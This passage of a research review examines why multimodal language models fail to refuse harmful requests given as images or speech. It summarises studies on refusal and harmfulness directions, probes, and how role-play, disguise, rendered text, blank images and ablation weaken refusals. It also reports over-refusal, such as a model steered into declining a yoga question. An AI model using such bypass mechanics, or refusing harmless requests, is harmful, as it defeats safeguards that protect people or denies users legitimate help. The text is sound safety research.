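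They then fine-tuned both models on 1,420 examples built from 710 ordinary photographs. Each photograph appeared once with a question that the photograph made dangerous, answered by a refusal and a safer suggestion, and once with a harmless question and a helpful answer. The safe rates rose to 70% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 74% for LLaVA. Needless refusals on a separate set of harmless requests rose from 0.2% to 7% and 6%, respectively. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained with two versions of a much more elaborate procedure, based on reinforcement learning, it reached safe rates of about 60% and refused more than 40% of the harmless requests.

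Each photograph appeared with both refusals and answers, so the models could not succeed by refusing certain photographs. They could still have learned to refuse based on the question alone. The training set never pairs a risky question with a photograph that makes it harmless, so the style of the question predicts refusal as well as the question and photograph together do. Lee and colleagues say that the trained models do answer when either half of a harmful pair is replaced with a harmless one, which would rule out this shortcut.

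Lee and colleagues also searched the trained models for directions that distinguish harmful combinations from harmless ones. Several standard methods found directions that separated the two perfectly, but removing these from Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered its safe rate by only 2.5 to 7.5 points, less than the 10.5 points from removing random directions. Other methods had larger effects, but mostly because the model's output stopped making sense. A direction chosen for its effect on refusal, rather than for how well it detected harm, brought the safe rate down to 19% while the answers stayed coherent. A direction that detects harmful combinations therefore doesn't necessarily control how the model responds to them.

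The same intervention made Qwen2.5-VL-7B comply with requests whose harm was explicit in the text. An intervention aimed at explicit harm also weakened the model's safety on combinations, though it reduced coherence more. After training, the two kinds of refusal evidently share part of their mechanism, much as refusals of text and pictures do in the VISAFE models. The results come from two models of about 7 billion parameters, and half of the 167 test items were used to find the direction.

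### The hypotheses that survive

The input channel alone no longer explains failed refusals in several recent models. Seven of the ten models in the VISAFE study refuse a plainly harmful request almost as often when it is written in an image as when it is given as text, and *VoxSafeBench* found much the same for explicit requests in speech. The channel remains a plausible explanation for older models such as LLaVA 1.5, which refused almost none of the image versions in *MMAligner*'s matched pairs, although those versions also changed the wording. An image makes some newer models more cautious.

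When harm is explicit, most of these models are best described as responding to the words in the input. This explains why they refuse rendered text more often than harmful scenes, and why they refuse some harmless questions when the attached picture contains a harmful sentence. Typical cues add needless refusals, but they leave too many refusals of harmful requests unexplained to be the main cause.

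The hypothesis that refusal follows the harm of the whole request fits some behavior. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, treated the same rendered words differently depending on the question. The hypothesis fits poorly when no words express the harm, because models often miss such harm. Most of the failures in *CSR-Bench* persisted when the whole request was text, so a low refusal rate on harmful combinations of pictures and questions is mostly a problem with implicit harm rather than a modality gap.

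## Whether the model recognizes the harm it does not refuse

A model whose refusals depend mostly on explicit words may still recognize the harm in requests that it answers. Refusal rates can't show whether it does, because a model that misses the harm and one that detects it but helps anyway both comply. Distinguishing them requires evidence of recognition other than refusal.

### Three accounts of a missing refusal

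Suppose a model refuses the typed request for a message that tricks the user's grandmother, but writes the message when the words arrive in a picture. If the model read every word, there are three possible accounts of what happened inside it:

- *Unrecognized harm:* the model works out what the user wants but does not represent it as harmful.
- *Unused recognition:* the model represents the request as harmful, but this does not lead to a refusal.
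- *Missed trigger:* refusal begins only when the activations enter a certain region, and the picture keeps them outside it.

The missed-trigger account can be combined with either of the others because it doesn't depend on whether the model recognized the harm. The table shows what each account predicts for a harmful request in a picture.

| Account | Internal signal of harm | If researchers push the activations toward refusal | If they remove a shift common to all pictures |
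|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognized harm | Weak or absent | The model refuses | It still answers |
| Unused recognition | Strong | It refuses, unless the picture has disabled the steps that produce refusals | It still answers |
| Missed trigger | Strong or weak | It refuses | It refuses if the signal of harm is strong |

Models' answers provide some evidence that they recognize harm in requests they do not refuse. Han and colleagues found that models often identified the harm of a request in one prompt and helped with it in another. In *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, some answers raised safety concerns and then gave the harmful procedure anyway. An answer without a warning is harder to interpret, since a model may recognize a danger and not mention it. A damaged model can also refuse without showing that it recognizes the specific hazard, so Lee and colleagues had a judge model rate awareness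 of the hazard separately from refusal. But a judge can rate only what the model writes, so researchers also look for recognition in the model's activations.

### The refusal direction

The standard method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of 13 open chat models given only typed requests. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations at the tokens between the instruction and the model's answer, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one: $\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$. Each combination of layer and token position gives a candidate direction, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best without otherwise changing the model's behavior much.

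Removing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Treating refusal as a single direction is probably a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those over safety and those over a model's limited abilities, and found that they differed. But adding each one to the activations had much the same effect, so a single direction is still a useful summary of how a text model comes to refuse.

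The direction, computed as the difference between the averages, could represent harm, refusal or both, because the harmful instructions were also the ones that the models normally refused.

### Harm and refusal in text models

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful instructions that a text model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the activations for accepted harmful instructions were closer to those for other harmful instructions. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, they were closer to those for accepted harmless instructions. The activations reflected harm at the end of the instruction and the model's decision a few tokens later.

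The difference between the harmful and harmless averages at the end of the instruction is the *harmfulness direction*. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues. (This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone can't show that the two differ in meaning. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a user's request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". If the refusal direction made requests seem more harmful,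 it would have pushed both answers toward "Certainly".

However, the test doesn't show that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment unchanged. "No" is a typical refusal word, so a push toward refusal words would produce "No" for the cake whatever the model's judgment. In an online discussion, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may mostly elicit refusal words, and that it would be worth studying whether models represent the idea of declining at all. This may explain the yoga answer. Gemma may have only begun a refusal and then continued it with the kind of reason refusals usually contain, without coming to see yoga as dangerous.

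The harmfulness signal also detects some requests that get past refusal. Zhao and colleagues report that, on harmful requests where persuasion had overcome Qwen2's refusals, a classifier using the model's own signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. When they fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the signal hardly changed. Both results are consistent with models recognizing harm but not using that recognition to refuse.

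Models may acquire much of this signal before safety training. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their finished versions, again with text only. A linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless prompts using the base models' activations, and later training, including safety training, did not make this systematically easier. Later training did change how the models turned the signal into refusal. In all 18 pairs, the finished model's feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, favored refusal words more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The last quarter of the layers produced a median of 23% of this effect in the base models and 64% in the finished ones. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* reports that directions taken from late in pretraining can steer the finished model, though only modestly. If this is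 right, safety training mostly connects an existing signal of harm to refusal, and that connection has failed when a model recognizes harm but does not refuse.

### Why a classifier's success is not yet recognition

Many of these findings depend on whether a simple classifier, or *probe*, can separate harmful from harmless inputs using the model's activations. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that this success can be misleading. Its probes for text models were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets used in training, but the same kind of probe identified between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two other datasets.

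Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content but kept the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When the researchers reworded the requests to remove the typical phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% in the models tested, which shows that the probes had learned to detect the phrasing.

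Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the activations encode a stable notion of harm. But the experiment shows only what the probes learned, and the activations may contain more. Harm and a certain phrasing went together in the training data, so a probe could succeed by detecting either one, even if the model represented both. Zhao and colleagues' question about the cake is stronger evidence that a model represents harm than a probe's accuracy is, because adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm. A direction that only marked a style of phrasing would not obviously have that effect.

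### Bypasses that change the perceived harm

Some jailbreaks seem to weaken the model's internal signal of harm. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied 26 types of jailbreak on seven text models with 352 harmful requests. They computed a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless rewrites that kept most of the words. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks made the activations at the end of the instruction less similar to this direction.

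An intervention by Ball and colleagues supports the idea that lower perceived harm helps bypasses succeed. They computed the average change in activations that each type of bypass caused, then subtracted that change while the model processed requests that had succeeded through various bypasses. In Vicuna 13B, only 2% of these requests still succeeded. When the researchers first removed the harmfulness component from the change they subtracted, 48% succeeded, so much of the protection had come from restoring perceived harm. But lower perceived harm explains only part of the failures. In MPT 7B, removing the component made little difference, with success rates of 5% and 7%. Bypasses that reduced the harmfulness signal more were also not reliably more successful.

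Ball and colleagues validated their direction by showing that adding it makes models refuse harmless questions. But Zhao and colleagues found that adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction does this, so the test doesn't distinguish between them. Ball and colleagues took their direction from the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found the signal of harm, but it may still contain some refusal.

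*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions separately in text models and found a different pattern for each of three types of bypass. A role-play method left the harmfulness signal intact and suppressed the refusal signal, as expected if the model recognizes harm but does not act on that recognition. A method that disguises the request suppressed both signals. A rewording method suppressed the harmfulness signal and left the refusal signal active, but the model still complied. This last result is puzzling if the refusal direction controls refusal, and it suggests that the direction's value at one layer and position does not fully determine what the model does.

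The harm signal often returned once the model began to answer. Chua and colleagues averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of the response and found a strong harm signal for the role-play and rewording methods and a weaker one for the disguised requests. A model can therefore fail to detect the harm in a request but detect it in its own answer.

All of these studies used typed requests, and most of the bypasses changed much more than the form of the request. The studies establish that language models sometimes fail to recognize harm and sometimes recognize it and comply anyway, but they don't establish which happens when a plain request is given as an image or a recording.

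### Pushing image inputs toward refusal

*MMAligner* contains the most direct intervention on images. Zhang and colleagues computed such a direction from harmless typed requests and harmful ones that the model refused. They then took 20 harmless inputs in each modality and found the smallest push along this direction that turned each answer into a refusal. For each modality, they used the median push, $\tau$, as the *refusal boundary*.

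Next, they took 50 other harmless requests with images for each of four models and changed the activation $\mathbf{e}$ at one layer to

$$\mathbf{e}' = \mathbf{e} + \tau\,\hat{\mathbf{d}},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is the text-derived direction, scaled to length 1. For comparison, they made pushes of the same size in the opposite direction and at a right angle to it. They also measured how many harmful inputs were already inside the boundary without any push. The table gives both sets of results.

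| Model | Harmless image inputs refused after a push along the direction | After the opposite push | After a push at a right angle | Harmful typed requests inside the boundary | Harmful requests with images inside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 6% | 4% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 68% | 8% | 18% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 92% | 0% | 0% | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 82% | 0% | 0% | 89.0% | 51.9% |

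Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safety mechanism learned from text remains intact when images are present, but that harmful image inputs fail to reach the region where it operates.

The pushes show that the steps that produce refusals still work when an image is present. Those steps could have worked only for typed input. The high percentages in the first column partly reflect the size of the push, since a push equal to the median threshold should by definition turn about half of similar inputs into refusals. The contrast with the other two pushes is more informative, because it shows that a direction found in text specifically controls refusal when an image is present.

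But the requests in this experiment were harmless, and the models refused them because the researchers had changed their activations. The experiment shows that the output mechanism works, much as pressing the test button on a smoke alarm shows that the siren works but not that the alarm detects smoke. A model that did not recognize that a request in a picture was harmful would produce the same result.

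The share of harmful inputs inside the boundary adds less than it seems to, because Zhang and colleagues defined the boundary by where refusal begins. Inputs inside it should mostly be ones the model refuses. As expected, the two rates were close for Qwen2.5-VL, with 42.6% of harmful image requests inside the boundary and 49.8% refused. The measurement locates the failure at a layer before the model starts writing, but it doesn't explain why the activations fell short of the boundary.

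Activations for harmful requests with images could fall short of refusal for two reasons. An image might shift harmful and harmless activations alike away from refusal, in which case the model could still register the harm but fail to refuse. Or it might bring harmful and harmless activations closer together because the model registers less of the harm. Zhang and colleagues report that harmful requests with images lie much closer to harmless ones than harmful typed requests do, which suggests a weaker signal along the refusal direction and not only a common shift. But that direction separates refused harmful requests from harmless ones, so the weaker signal could reflect weaker recognition of harm, a weaker tendency to refuse, or both.

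The models' engagement with the requests also does not prove that they recognized harm. Qwen2.5-VL repeated the phrase about installing hidden cameras before helping, so it clearly understood the activity, but it may not have recognized that the activity would violate someone's privacy.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the models to move harmful image inputs across the boundary. This raised the average refusal rate on harmful image requests to 99% and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by less than 2%. The training needed little data, which suggests that the models already had much of what they needed to tell harmful image requests from harmless ones. However, the data included labeled examples of both, so the models could have learned part of the distinction from them.

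### A component common to all pictures

D'Incà and colleagues come closer to testing recognition, because any change their method, MARS, makes to a model's activations depends on what the model already represents. They too computed a refusal direction from text, then asked three recent models to caption safe and unsafe photographs. In Gemma 3, the raw activations for both kinds of photograph pointed strongly toward refusal, and the direction hardly separated safe photographs from unsafe ones in any of the three models. Amplifying the component along the direction at one layer made Gemma 3 refuse 96.4% of the safe photographs.

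The researchers suspected that all pictures share a component that happens to point toward refusal. To estimate it, they averaged the activations for randomly colored images, which have no meaningful content, and subtracted this average from each photograph's activation:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{neutral}}.$$

Afterward, unsafe photographs pointed toward refusal and safe ones toward acceptance.

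The safe and unsafe photographs already differed along the text refusal direction before the subtraction, but the large common component made the difference look negligible. Subtracting the same vector from every activation can't change how far apart two activations lie along a direction. Suppose an unsafe photograph has a value of 9 along the refusal direction, a safe one has a value of 7, and the neutral average is 8. Subtracting the average changes the values to 1 and –1, so the gap is 2 both before and after. But D'Incà and colleagues measured separation by cosine similarity, which divides each value by the length of the whole vector. If the original vectors have a length of 20, the two similarities are 0.45 and 0.35. If the subtraction reduces the length to 2, they become 0.5 and –0.5.

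The complete method pushes an input toward refusal only if its corrected activation already points in that direction. This raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on one set of harmful videos by 59.4 points, while the models kept most of their usefulness on ordinary tasks. The objection to *MMAligner*'s pushes is weaker here because the same rule applied to every input, so refusals could concentrate on harmful inputs only if the model's own activations distinguished them from harmless ones.

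Transfer from text also partly answers Wang and colleagues' concern about probes. A direction computed from typed requests can't reflect the visual style of unsafe photographs. It could still respond to typical dangerous objects, if the model represents a picture of a gun and the word "gun" in similar ways. Describing an unsafe photograph is also different from carrying out a harmful request. MARS is therefore good evidence that models detect alarming content in pictures and represent it in a form related to refusal, but weaker evidence that they evaluate the consequences of answering.

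MARS and *MMAligner* seem to disagree about whether images move activations toward refusal or away from it. The differences in their models and tasks may be enough to explain this, but they also measured from different starting points. D'Incà and colleagues compared raw activations with a direction, while Zhang and colleagues estimated a separate boundary for each modality because the shift in activations needed to cause a refusal differs between text and images. An image can therefore add a large component in the direction of refusal and still leave the model far from refusing.

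Other work on images gives only indirect evidence that models recognize harm. *HiddenDetect* (2025) converts the activations at each layer into scores for words and checks how closely they match typical refusal words. For unsafe inputs, the match appears in the middle layers and weakens toward the final ones. This suggests that some refusals begin to form and then fade, which resembles recognizing harm without acting on it, but the method detects signs of refusal rather than recognition of harm. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) alters the model's internal processing to make the difference between harmful and harmless image inputs clearer, then trains a classifier to label them from the model's output scores. Because the model was altered first, the result provides little evidence about the original model.

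### Spoken requests

For speech, Foo and Lee tested which parts of a model refusal depends on. They measured a model's leaning toward refusal by the scores $z_t$ that it gives to possible first tokens of an answer:

$$G = \log\sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log\sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t},$$

where $R$ contains refusal openers and $C$ contains openers that signal compliance. They then removed a direction separating harmful from harmless requests at one place in the network at a time and tested the effect on categories of harm that they had not used to compute it.

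In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at a middle layer of the language backbone lowered $G$ by 7.10, enough to erase the model's average leaning toward refusal. Removing the corresponding direction at the layer connecting the audio encoder to the backbone lowered it by only 0.013. On speech, a direction computed from typed requests had 99% of the effect of one computed from speech. Refusal of speech in this model evidently depends on much the same direction as refusal of text. The largest effects were also in the backbone in the other four models.

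Foo and Lee avoid calling this a harmfulness direction. Their harmless requests followed templates, while the harmful ones were phrased naturally. When they computed the direction with naturally phrased harmless requests, the drop in $G$ shrank to 1.79, so much of the original effect may have come from phrasing. They also found that harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly separable at an early layer where removing the direction lowered $G$ by only 0.10, so information can be present at a layer without refusal depending on it there. Qwen2.5-Omni refused all of the harmful spoken requests in their behavioral test before any intervention, so the experiment explains successful refusals of speech but provides little evidence about why refusal sometimes fails.

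*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this, reporting that steering methods from text models fail on audio. The researchers computed two vectors from the activations of Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio on spoken requests. One was the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, and the other was the difference between activations on harmful requests that the model refused and those it answered. Adding either vector made the models less safe.

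The first failure is unsurprising, because Arditi and colleagues produced refusals by adding the harmful average minus the harmless one, and Lin and colleagues added the reverse. That should move the model's activations for a harmful request toward those for a harmless one and reduce refusals. Their second vector does point toward refusal, so its failure is evidence against the idea that audio activations yield a usable direction. But Foo and Lee shifted a different model toward refusing harmless spoken requests by adding a direction computed from speech. The two studies differ in their models, data and measures, and their results don't show which of these differences matters.

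Lin and colleagues' own solution agrees with Foo and Lee's main result that a direction from text controls refusal of speech. Lin and colleagues computed a vector from typed refusal prompts, such as "I cannot assist with that", and it increased refusal of harmful speech. As with *MMAligner*, controlling refusal does not show that the model recognizes harm. In a later comparison in *AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), *SARSteer* reduced unsafe answers from Qwen2-Audio but increased its refusals of harmless spoken requests by 41.6 points.

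Liao and colleagues also tested whether the models recognize harm. In six audio models, they trained a probe at each layer to distinguish harmful recordings that had led to unsafe answers from harmless recordings that had led to safe ones. The two groups became easier to separate in the middle and later layers, while the probability of refusal words stayed near zero. They conclude that the models retained information about the risk but did not use it to refuse.

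The low probability of refusal is expected, because the researchers selected recordings that the models did not refuse. The evidence that the models recognize harm therefore depends on the probe, which may have learned to detect something else. The harmful recordings came from collections of bypass attempts, some with altered audio or several speakers, while the harmless ones were apparently ordinary synthesized requests, so a probe that detected unusual audio would have done well. Liao and colleagues built a defense around a similar signal and found that it also worked on a collection left out of its training, cutting unsafe answers from 17.9% to 2.6% on average, but that collection also consisted of bypass attempts. To rule out the possibility that the probe detects unusual audio, they would need harmless requests altered in the same ways as the harmful ones.

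### What follows for "does not understand harm"

The claim that a model does not understand harm can mean that it has no general grasp of harm, or that it fails to apply what it grasps to a particular input. If a model misses the harm in a picture but recognizes it in the typed version, that supports only the second, weaker claim. It would support the first only if the model's responses to typed requests also turned out to depend on phrasing.

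Unused recognition counts against both claims. If a model represents a request as harmful and carries it out anyway, its safety training has failed to connect recognition with refusal for that kind of input. More training on what is harmful might then do little, whereas training that strengthens the connection could help. Chua and colleagues tried this in text models by fine-tuning them so that the harmfulness and refusal signals rise together, and the success rate of bypasses fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. (The training also included examples of refusals, which may account for part of the gain.)

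A model that fails to refuse a harmful input may or may not have recognized the harm. One test is to correct for a shift common to all pictures. If the model then refuses harmful pictures and still answers harmless ones, it already had the information it needed to tell them apart. If it refuses both or neither, it may never have recognized the harm.

The most plausible reading of the evidence is that models partly recognize harm in images. They represent some of what makes a picture unsafe along a direction they also use for text, but in *MMAligner*'s models the difference between harmful and harmless requests was smaller with images than with text. For speech, refusal runs through the same backbone, but it is still uncertain whether models recognize the harm in the spoken requests they answer. A failure to refuse does not justify the claim that the model has no grasp of harm in either case.

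Zhao and colleagues' question test could settle much of this if researchers applied it to matched pairs. They would compute a harmfulness direction from harmful typed requests and harmless ones with nearly the same wording, then select requests that a model refuses as text but answers as pictures or speech. If the activations for the answered versions lie with those of harmful requests, and the model answers that the request could cause harm, it has recognized the harm and helped anyway. If both results are the opposite, it has not recognized the harm.

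## Whether the safety training or the added encoder is at fault

A model that recognizes the harm in a picture and helps anyway may still have had sound safety training. Developers usually teach a text model to refuse before they connect an image or audio encoder to it, and this later step could disrupt refusals that used to work. Training on images or audio might damage the model's ability to refuse. Or that ability might stay intact, but the connecting layer might turn pictures into activations unlike any that text produces, which then fail to trigger a refusal.

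Typed requests help to separate these explanations. Let $B$ be the share of harmful typed requests that the original text model handles safely, $T$ the share that the finished multimodal model handles safely, and $I$ the finished model's share when the same requests arrive as images. The total loss of safety is

$$B - I = (B - T) + (T - I).$$

General damage to refusal appears in $B - T$. It does not alone explain the gap between modalities, $T - I$, because the typed and image requests go to the same damaged model.

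### Refusals lost while learning to see

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) started with the smallest chat version of Llama 2, a text model that already refused well, and trained it to handle images using LLaVA's public training data. They first removed any text or images that classifiers marked as unsafe, so harmful examples were unlikely to have caused any rise in harmful answers. Before the training, the model gave harmful answers to 10.4% of typed test requests. Afterward it gave them to 54.4%, although it did about as well as before on ordinary language tasks. On tests with pictures, the figure was 96.2%.

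Most of the typed requests came from WildJailbreak, a collection of attempts to get past refusals. On SORRY-Bench, the more standard set, harmful answers rose from 6.5% to 26.2%, so safety got worse, but by less than the average suggests.

The model's refusal rate on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous also fell, from 68% to 19.6%. If every safe answer counts as a refusal, $d'$ (a measure of how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests) was about 0.79 before the visual training and 0.75 after it. This calculation is rough because some safe answers are not refusals, but it suggests that the training mainly made the model less likely to refuse any request, harmful or harmless.

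Lee and colleagues repeated the training but kept fixed the layers that earlier research had linked to refusal, to preserve the refusals the text model had learned. The rate of harmful answers, averaged over the typed and picture tests, fell from 75% to 66%, but most of the improvement was on typed requests and little was on pictures.

Adding safety examples with pictures to the training had the opposite effect. Harmful answers fell to 3.1% on the picture tests but only to 44.8% on the typed ones, so the model was now safer with pictures than with text. The picture and typed tests contain different requests, which makes the exact difference hard to interpret. Still, the design of the model had not changed, so an image encoder does not inevitably make a model less safe with pictures. (The new refusals did not cover everything. On SIUO, where the harm lies in the combination of picture and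 question, 39.5% of answers were still harmful.)

Other models still refused harmful text after vision was added. Xu and colleagues tested three models from 2023 and 2024 and their text backbones, using harmful photographs and captions of them. The table gives their results for pictures of guns, along with those for Llama 2. Each figure is the share of answers that a judge model did not rate as harmful.

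| Finished model | Text backbone, typed requests ($B$) | Finished model, typed requests ($T$) | Finished model, pictures ($I$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with vision | 89.6% | 45.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.4% | 86.9% | 5.7% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 52.5% | 51.9% | 2.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 39.5% | 39.3% | 0.8% |

In Qwen-VL-Chat, damage to text refusals explains none of the 81-point gap. The low scores for pictures may partly reflect the task, since the models only had to describe the pictures, and describing a photograph of a gun is rarely dangerous. But Qwen-VL-Chat refused the equivalent task when given a caption.

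### Harmless training and spoken requests

Audio models allow a cleaner test of damage because developers who adapt them often leave the encoder unchanged. When they do, any loss of refusal must come from changes elsewhere in the model. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) trained three finished models further on harmless spoken questions. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to 0.2% to 7.7% of the spoken requests in one test set.

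The result depended heavily on the choice of harmless recordings. When Kimi-Audio trained on a random quarter of one collection, its rate of harmful answers rose from 4.6% to 5.4%. When it trained on the quarter closest in meaning to harmful requests, the rate reached 87.1%. Training on recordings that only sounded similar to harmful ones weakened Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals but made Audio Flamingo 3 slightly safer.

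Roh and colleagues then trained two of the models on transcripts of the same questions. The table compares the results for the quarter of the questions closest in meaning to harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful answers before | After training on recordings | After training on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 20.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 9.4% | 16.4% |

They attribute the contrast to how audio enters each model. In Audio Flamingo 3, a connecting layer compresses the encoder's output, which may put speech far from the text on which the model learned to refuse. Qwen2.5-Omni passes the output on with little change, so speech stays closer to text, and training on text disturbs refusal more. This explanation is plausible, but comparing two models that differ in many other ways cannot confirm it.

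The training seems to have weakened the models' tendency to refuse more than their ability to refuse. A system prompt telling them to refuse harmful requests reduced harmful answers on this test set to close to zero. Roh and colleagues also conclude from the models' activations that the models still detected harm. That evidence is weaker, especially for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose refusal direction came from comparing 519 refused requests with only one answered request.

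The experiment shows that training on harmless data easily weakens these models' refusals, and that the form of the data can determine how much refusal is lost. It does not explain why other models answer spoken requests, because these models already refused most of them.

### Pictures as unfamiliar activations

In 2024, Xu and colleagues suggested that when a model still refuses harmful requests in text but not in pictures, the fault lies in the connection between the image encoder and the language model. They found the layers where words such as "sorry" started to become more likely when a model refused text. In those layers, the activations for a picture and its caption were much less alike than their meanings would suggest. When the researchers added the caption's average activation to the picture's, the model gave more safe responses, and the increase was largest when they did this in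 those layers. However, the caption's activation also carries the caption's content, so this partly amounts to giving the model the text version.

Their remedy, text-guided alignment, kept the usual training on pictures and answers but also trained the model to give each picture activations close to those of its caption at every layer. It used no safety training on pictures. Safe responses to harmful photographs rose from under 2% in LLaVA 1.6 to between 9% and 31%, depending on the category. The text backbone handled only 12% to 52% of the captions safely, so pictures now received about half to three-quarters of the protection that text did. Part of the gain may come from a related piece of text that the method retrieves and gives to the model with each picture, though the same retrieved text did not help an ordinary LLaVA much.

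*ReGap* is a simpler method with the same aim. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, found that models whose image and text representations lay further apart gave more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71. They had only a handful of models, so the correlation alone is weak evidence. They then intervened on the distance. While the connecting layer learned from captioned pictures, they minimized

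$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert v_a - t_b \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the caption, the $v_a$ are the picture's $m$ vectors, the $t_b$ are the caption's $n$ vectors, and $\alpha$ keeps the two terms on a similar scale. The added term pulls the picture's vectors toward those of the words.

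In a version of LLaVA 1.5, ReGap lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 50.4% to 44.8% on average across seven tests. The text backbone's rate was 12.4%, so ReGap removed about 15% of the excess. Scores on ordinary visual tasks fell by about one point. The rate of unsafe answers fell by 9 points in ShareGPT4V and 24 points in MiniGPT-4.

The gains were uneven in a revealing way. LLaVA improved most, by 16 points, on harmful typed requests accompanied by a related photograph. On FigStep, which puts the request into the picture as rendered text, the rate barely moved, from 59.0% to 58.8%. ReGap seems to have reduced the disturbance that a picture causes to the refusal of typed words, but in this model it did not make words in a picture count as typed words do. (ShareGPT4V did improve on FigStep, by 12 points.)

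### Does a better connection clear the safety training?

None of the added training terms contains an example of a refusal. If bringing pictures closer to text makes a model refuse more, then its earlier safety training had taught it something useful about those requests, but the connection kept that from taking effect. The activation studies by D'Incà and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues fit this reading.

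A critic can reply that a deep disposition to refuse should survive the unfamiliar activations that an image produces, because the model's knowledge survives them. The model can still describe the picture, read the words in it and answer questions about it.

The model can describe a picture but fails to refuse a harmful request in one partly because its training on images covered only description. The caption loss rewards the connecting layer for delivering whatever helps the backbone describe a picture, but not for delivering whatever the backbone uses to refuse. Visual abilities therefore survive because of that training, and their survival does not show that they are more deeply rooted than refusal.

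But blank images give the critic a better case. Zhang, Feng and colleagues added one to harmful requests that were still fully typed, so the connection did not have to carry any of the request's content. Harmful answers from the open model Pixtral 12B rose from 48% to 81%. The model had the same visual training with and without the image, so damage from that training cannot explain the difference either. If a blank image can weaken the disposition to refuse this much, that disposition covers only a narrow range of inputs, whichever component causes the disturbance.

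Sensitivity to attachments does not always require an encoder, either. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 14% of a set of sensitive but harmless requests when it had no system prompt. A short prompt telling it to respond to the text raised this to 24%, and adding a mention of an attached file raised it to 40%, although there was no file. Text alone caused this change, though the change was toward more caution.

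Where a blank image weakens refusal, the safety training and the connection are not competing explanations, because changing either could prevent the failure. 

### Changes of form within text

Rewordings and translations provide a control, because they involve no encoder and no training in a new modality.

Broomfield and colleagues tested six commercial models from 2024 on several forms of the same requests. They used 500 harmful instructions in English and smaller samples in Welsh and Tamil. They counted a failure if the model gave any harmful help in three attempts. The table averages their results for plain text and for rendered text without further disguise. One model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, failed on 72% of the single pictures, so the last column leaves it out.

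| Form of the request | Failures, all six models | Failures without Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Welsh text | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| Tamil text | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| English in one picture | 20.2% | 9.8% |
| English spread over several pictures | 24.5% | 23.4% |

For five of the six models, putting a request into one picture caused no more failures on average than translating it. The comparison probably understates the effect of language, since the models understood only about 45% of the typed requests in Welsh and Tamil. Spreading the words over several pictures caused more failures than either change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on none of the requests in a single picture and on 25% of those spread over several, although the encoder and the words were the same.

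Splitting typed requests over several turns of a conversation raised failures only slightly on average, from 21.0% to 24.1%. But of the requests that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 42% did so only over several turns and 8% only in a single turn. Both versions also contained other changes meant to get past refusals, so this comparison is weak evidence about plain requests.

### Newer controls

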